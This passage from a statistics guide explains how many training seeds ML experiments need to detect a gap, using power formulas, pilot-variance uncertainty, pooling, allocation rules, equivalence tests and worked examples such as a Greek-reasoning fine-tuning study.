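Δ is the gap the team wants to detect, σ is the standard deviation across seeds, and n is the number of runs per condition. The difference between the two means has a standard error of σ√(2/n), and an estimate is significant at the 0.05 threshold if it is at least z₁ = 1.96 standard errors from zero. About 80% of estimates fall no more than z₂ = 0.84 standard errors below the true gap, so 80% power requires a true gap of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. For 90% power, z₂ is 1.28. Setting Δ equal to z₁ + z₂ standard errors and solving for n gives n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)²/Δ².

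The formula treats σ as known, so it gives too few runs when the team has to estimate σ from a small experiment. Tang (2018), in *A noniterative sample size procedure for tests based on t distributions*, describes a correction by Guenther that adds z₁²/4 runs to each group. At the 0.05 threshold this is 0.96, or in practice one extra run of each intervention. Medical researchers use the same rule when they assign whole clinics or schools to a treatment, where a clinic is like a run and its patients are like the run's graded answers. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* reports Snedecor and Cochran's suggestion to add one cluster to each arm.

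| Gap to detect | Formula | With correction | Runs of each | Exact power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points | 14.0 | 14.9 | 15 | 80% |
| 5 points | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6 | 79% |
| 9 points | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3 | 83% |

For 90% power, the numbers rise to 20, 8 and 4. Tang notes that Guenther's correction is still slightly too small and adds another small term, which would raise the middle row from six runs to seven.

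The required number of runs grows with the inverse square of Δ, the gap to be detected, so halving Δ roughly quadruples the number of runs. The choice of Δ therefore matters more than any refinement of the formula. Δ should be the smallest difference that would change the team's decision, for example about which method to adopt. The gap observed in a pilot experiment is a poor substitute because teams tend to pursue ideas whose pilots happened to look good, so the observed gap is likely to be larger than the true one.

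### Seed counts in reinforcement learning

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two sets of five runs of the same reinforcement learning algorithm on a simulated running task. Welch's test found a significant difference between the two sets (p = 0.031). One false positive is unremarkable at the 0.05 threshold, so they also drew many random pairs of groups from 42 runs of a single algorithm. With small groups, Welch's test gave false positives slightly more than 5% of the time.

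They then planned a comparison of two real variants. A pilot with five runs of each gave a large but non-significant gap (p = 0.1). By their calculation, five runs would miss a true gap of that size 51% of the time, and ten would miss it 19% of the time. With ten new runs of each, the difference was clear, at p = 0.0037. (The two miss rates are for a one-sided test, which looks for an advantage in only one direction. A two-sided test would need about 13 runs of each for 80% power.)

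Colas and colleagues also showed that a plan based on a small pilot can easily call for too few runs. A standard deviation estimated from five runs is only about 6% too low on average, but in a single pilot it can be 40% too low. In one of their examples, an error that large reduced the planned number of runs from 17 to 7. They recommended at least 20 runs in the pilot, and then more runs than the calculation prescribes. That is sensible when each run takes little compute, but few teams that fine-tune large language models have enough compute for 20 pilot runs.

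### Three seeds and a plan for eleven

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, by Ayoub Kirouane and Christos Petrocheilos (August 2026), is about reasoning rather than safety, but it shows the difficulty clearly. They fine-tuned open models to reason in Greek and measured accuracy on Greek questions in mathematics, common sense and logic. Accuracy did not improve, and for several weeks they blamed the training data and built five more datasets.

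Then they retrained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. Every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than that range, so they withdrew five conclusions they had written down.

Using the formula above with 90% power, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per group to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. They did not have the resources to run even 11 per group.

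Even those numbers are very uncertain, because three runs give only two degrees of freedom for estimating the variance. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate, or 2.3 to 27.7 points, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos report. The required number of runs depends on the square of the standard deviation, so the "11" could be as low as 3 or as high as 400.

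It is also doubtful that a bell curve describes these runs. Two of them gave nearly the same results, but in the third the logic score fell from about 55 to 36, and the model left out the requested final answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. Kirouane and Petrocheilos think this looks more like an occasional failure than symmetric scatter.

If some runs collapse, the important quantity is how often they do, and one collapse in three runs is compatible with any rate from about 1% to 91%. Showing that a new method cuts the rate from one in three to one in ten takes about 48 runs of each method for 80% power. If the true rate is one in three, a pilot of three runs will contain no collapse about 30% of the time.

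The noise depended heavily on the measure. In all three runs, the models almost always reasoned in Greek, while the original models never did in 1,000 attempts. The typical length of the reasoning also stayed between 132 and 152 words. Some effects are therefore obvious from a single run, and a team has to calculate power separately for each score it cares about.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos did find one effect on accuracy, by comparing fifteen models from across their project. The six trained only on examples with explicit reasoning averaged 73.6, while the nine that went through a second phase with other data added averaged 66.7 (permutation p = 0.0008). A single pair of runs could not have established this difference. However, the models also differed in which version of the data they used. Shuffling labels only among models with the same version left just 16 possible arrangements and raised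 p to 0.125. Kirouane and Petrocheilos acknowledge that a planned experiment with balanced versions would be more convincing.

### Better estimates of the noise

Pooling the runs of several interventions is usually the cheapest way to improve a variance estimate. The table shows how far the truth may lie from the estimate, with 95% confidence, if the scores are normal and the interventions have equal variance:

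| Runs behind the estimate | Degrees of freedom | True standard deviation | Runs required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of one intervention | 2 | 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate | 0.27 to 40 times the plan |
| 5 of one intervention | 4 | 0.60 to 2.9 times | 0.36 to 8.3 times |
| 5, 3 and 2 of three interventions | 7 | 0.66 to 2.04 times | 0.44 to 4.1 times |
| 5 of each of five interventions | 20 | 0.77 to 1.44 times | 0.59 to 2.1 times |

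The third row is the worked example. Its estimate is 2.8 points, but the true value could be anywhere from 1.9 to 5.8, so detecting a five-point gap might take anywhere from 3 to 22 runs of each intervention. That range is still wide, but far narrower than the one from three seeds.

Pooling also increases the power of the final analysis. If a team trains two interventions three times each, the comparison has four degrees of freedom and detects a five-point gap 38% of the time. If the team has also trained four other interventions three times each, pooling all six gives the same comparison 12 degrees of freedom and raises its power to 51%, without additional runs of the first two. The gain depends on the interventions having similar variances. In Han's experiment, pooling made three stable interventions look noisy because the fourth was unstable.

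A cautious team can plan for more noise than it observed. *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* describes a method by Browne, which replaces the estimated variance with the upper end of its one-sided 80% confidence interval. In the worked example, this raises the variance from 8 to 14.7 and the number of runs planned for a five-point gap from 6 to 11. For Kirouane and Petrocheilos, it would raise the number of seeds from 11 to about 46. This protects against underestimating the noise, but 80% of studies planned this way are larger than they need to be. According to simulations in *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, the excess can reach 50% after a small pilot.

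A team can also reasonably borrow a variance estimate from earlier studies if they used the same base model, training method and benchmark, and their scores were in a similar range. Otherwise, borrowing is risky because the noise can differ enormously between tasks, as Zhou and colleagues found. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared results from other models and recipes with their 7.7-point range, but they call this "an assumption carried across, not a measurement".

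A *hierarchical Bayesian model* offers a compromise between using a borrowed variance and ignoring it. It assumes that the variances of different interventions come from a common distribution, which it estimates from earlier studies and the new data together. In a common version, the estimated variance for one intervention is a weighted average:

(ν₀s₀² + νs²)/(ν₀ + ν)

Here s² is the variance among the new runs and ν is its degrees of freedom. The typical variance in earlier work is s₀², and ν₀ is the number of degrees of freedom that this earlier evidence counts for. The more similar the variances of earlier interventions were, the larger ν₀ is.

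Suppose earlier work suggests a variance of 8, weighted as six degrees of freedom, and three new runs happen to have similar scores, with a variance of 2. The combined estimate is (6 × 8 + 2 × 2)/8 = 6.5, which keeps the team from mistaking chance agreement for precision. But if the new runs have a variance of 40 because the intervention is unstable, the combined estimate is 16, which hides much of the instability. The team should also report the unadjusted scores.

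### Spending a fixed budget

If the total number of runs is fixed and the team wants to compare every pair of interventions, equal groups are generally best. If the team only wants to compare each intervention with the control, the control should have more runs than each intervention because its mean is used in every comparison.

Dunnett (1955), in *A Multiple Comparison Procedure for Comparing Several Treatments with a Control*, gives a simple rule. With p interventions besides the control, n runs of each and n₀ runs of the control, the variance of each comparison is proportional to 1/n + 1/n₀. For a fixed total n₀ + pn, this is smallest when

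n₀ = n√p

Suppose a team has 30 runs for a control and four safety methods. The rule gives the control ten runs and each method five:

| Division of 30 runs | Standard error, method against control | Standard error, method against method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 of everything | 1.63 points | 1.63 points |
| 10 of the control, 5 of each method | 1.55 points | 1.79 points |

The comparisons with the control become as precise as with about 33 runs in equal groups, but the comparisons between methods become less precise. Dunnett found that the best ratio is slightly below √p, and further below it when there are few degrees of freedom, so a small experiment should use a ratio between 1 and √p. Neuhäuser, Mackowiak and Ruxton (2021), in *Unequal sample sizes according to the square-root allocation rule are useful*, found substantial gains in power over equal groups across a broad range of circumstances.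 The exact optimum is harder to calculate and often adds very little power.

Dividing the runs differently can't make up for having far too few of them. Dunnett gives an example with five treatments, one of which is better than the control by one standard deviation while the others have no effect. To have an 80% chance of identifying that treatment and no other, a researcher needs 21 observations of each treatment and of the control. In the worked example, finding the one safety method out of five that lowers harmful compliance by 2.8 points (one standard deviation) would take 126 training runs.

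A more variable intervention should also get more runs. For a fixed total number of runs, the variance of the difference between two interventions' means, σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂, is smallest when the numbers of runs are proportional to the standard deviations. If the variances are 4 and 16, the more variable intervention should have twice as many runs as the other. With ten runs, a 3–7 split instead of 5–5 lowers the variance of the difference only from 4.0 to 3.6, and the team has to know beforehand which intervention is more variable. The team should then use Welch's test instead of the pooled test.

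If the two interventions also differ in compute per run, the number of runs for each should be proportional to its standard deviation divided by the square root of its compute per run. If the standard deviations are equal, an intervention that takes four times as much compute per run should get half as many runs.

The budget also has to cover testing. The variance of an intervention's mean score was σ²_run/n + σ²_measurement/(nm), where m is the number of times each model takes the test. Multiplying this by the total cost and choosing m to make the product as small as possible gives

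m = √[(cost of a run/cost of a test) × (σ²_measurement/σ²_run)]

Suppose one training run costs as much as 20 tests. With the more realistic noise estimates from the worked example, 1.25 for measurement and 6.75 for runs, m is 1.9, so the team should test each model twice and spend the rest of the budget on more training runs. With the largest possible measurement noise, 4.1 for measurement and 3.9 for runs, it should test each model four or five times. If a run costs as much as 1,000 tests, it should test each model about 14 times, even with the smaller estimate of measurement noise. The extra tests should use new prompts where possible.

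The number of runs needed also depends on the type of score and the statistical test. A graded score needs far fewer runs than a pass-or-fail verdict, as in Reveron-Fonseca's experiment. A permutation test on two interventions can reach the 0.05 threshold only with at least four runs of each.

### When the test finds no difference

A non-significant result from a few runs doesn't show that two interventions are equally safe. If the real gap is three points, an experiment with three runs of each will give a non-significant result 83% of the time. In the worked example, the comparison of A with B was not significant, but B could still be slightly worse than A or much better.

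To support a claim that two interventions have the same effect, the team needs to choose an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference it would regard as unimportant, before seeing the scores. The usual procedure tests whether the difference is above minus the margin and whether it is below plus the margin, each at the 0.05 threshold. The interventions count as equivalent if both tests are significant, which happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between those two limits.

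Suppose the margin is 3 points in either direction. The 90% interval for B's advantage over A runs from −0.9 to 8.9. It contains zero but extends well beyond 3, so the experiment establishes neither a difference nor equivalence.

Showing that two interventions are equivalent within a margin takes about as many runs as detecting a difference of that size. If the true means are identical and the standard deviation is 2.8 points, 80% power requires 16 runs of each intervention for a 3-point margin and 62 for a 1.5-point margin. If the true means differ by one point, the 3-point margin requires about 26 runs of each. With three runs of each, the 90% interval extends about 4.9 points on either side of the observed difference, so it would usually be too wide to fit within the 3-point margin even if the observed means were the same.

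Often the team needs only half of this claim. If a new method is cheaper than the old one, the team may only need to show that it isn't worse by more than the margin. Statisticians call this *non-inferiority*, and it requires only one of the two tests.

A confidence interval can rule out a worthwhile benefit even without a formal margin. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) compared methods of pretraining language models, mostly with three seeds each. One variant raised the model's prediction error (its loss) on some seeds and lowered it on others. The paper reports the largest improvement that its intervals allow, 0.0049 units of loss at one training budget and 0.0003 at a longer one, so readers can judge whether a gain that small would matter. They could not do this if the paper said only that it found no improvement.

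### With only one or two runs

When a team can do only a few runs, a third run of each intervention is especially valuable. With the noise in the worked example, going from two runs to three raises the chance of detecting a nine-point gap from 42% to 83%. Two runs of each intervention leave only two degrees of freedom, so the gap has to be at least 4.3 times the estimated standard deviation to be significant.

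If the new method is too expensive to repeat, the team can repeat the control instead and ask whether the new score would be unusual for a control run. With n control runs that have mean m and standard deviation s, the statistic for a single new score x is

t = (x − m)/[s√(1 + 1/n)]

with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The five control runs in the worked example have a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 2.9. A single run of a new method that scored 21 would give t = −3.44 and p = 0.026. Any score between about 23 and 41 would be compatible with ordinary variation in the control. This test assumes that the new method's runs vary as much as the control's, which a single run can't confirm.

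If each condition was run only once, the team can still compare the gap between conditions with a standard deviation from similar earlier work, as long as it says where that figure comes from. An effect that recurs in several related runs is also better evidence than an isolated one. In a later experiment, Kirouane and Petrocheilos used reinforcement learning to make a model give its final answer in the requested form. They trained each condition once, starting from the same fine-tuned model, which left out the answer line on 24.1% of questions. Training with random rewards left the rate at 22.1%, but three versions of the real reward lowered it to between 2.5% and 5.6%.

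The three versions weren't true replicates, because their rewards differed and they shared a seed. Still, a drop that large occurred in all three and not with random rewards, which is hard to attribute to luck. Accuracy also rose by about 3.4 points in these runs, but Kirouane and Petrocheilos claim no gain because changing the seed alone had moved accuracy by 7.7 points.

If the evidence is weaker than this, the team should describe its scores without testing whether the methods differ. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* does this for its main comparisons and says that a conclusive test would need at least five seeds per condition. Five is a sensible minimum, but it gives 80% power only for gaps of about two standard deviations. The paper also applies Welch's test to the loss at successive training steps, while warning that these steps are not independent. A p-value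 from that test doesn't help predict what another run would do, so it is better to leave it out.

The number of runs behind each result should be easy to find, especially when it varies. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) defines a replicate as a training run from one initial seed and lists the counts for each part of the study. In one set of experiments, the smaller models have three to five seeds per size and the larger ones one to three. The paper names the comparisons that rest on a single run, and it treats checkpoints from the same run as repeated measurements, not as new replicates.
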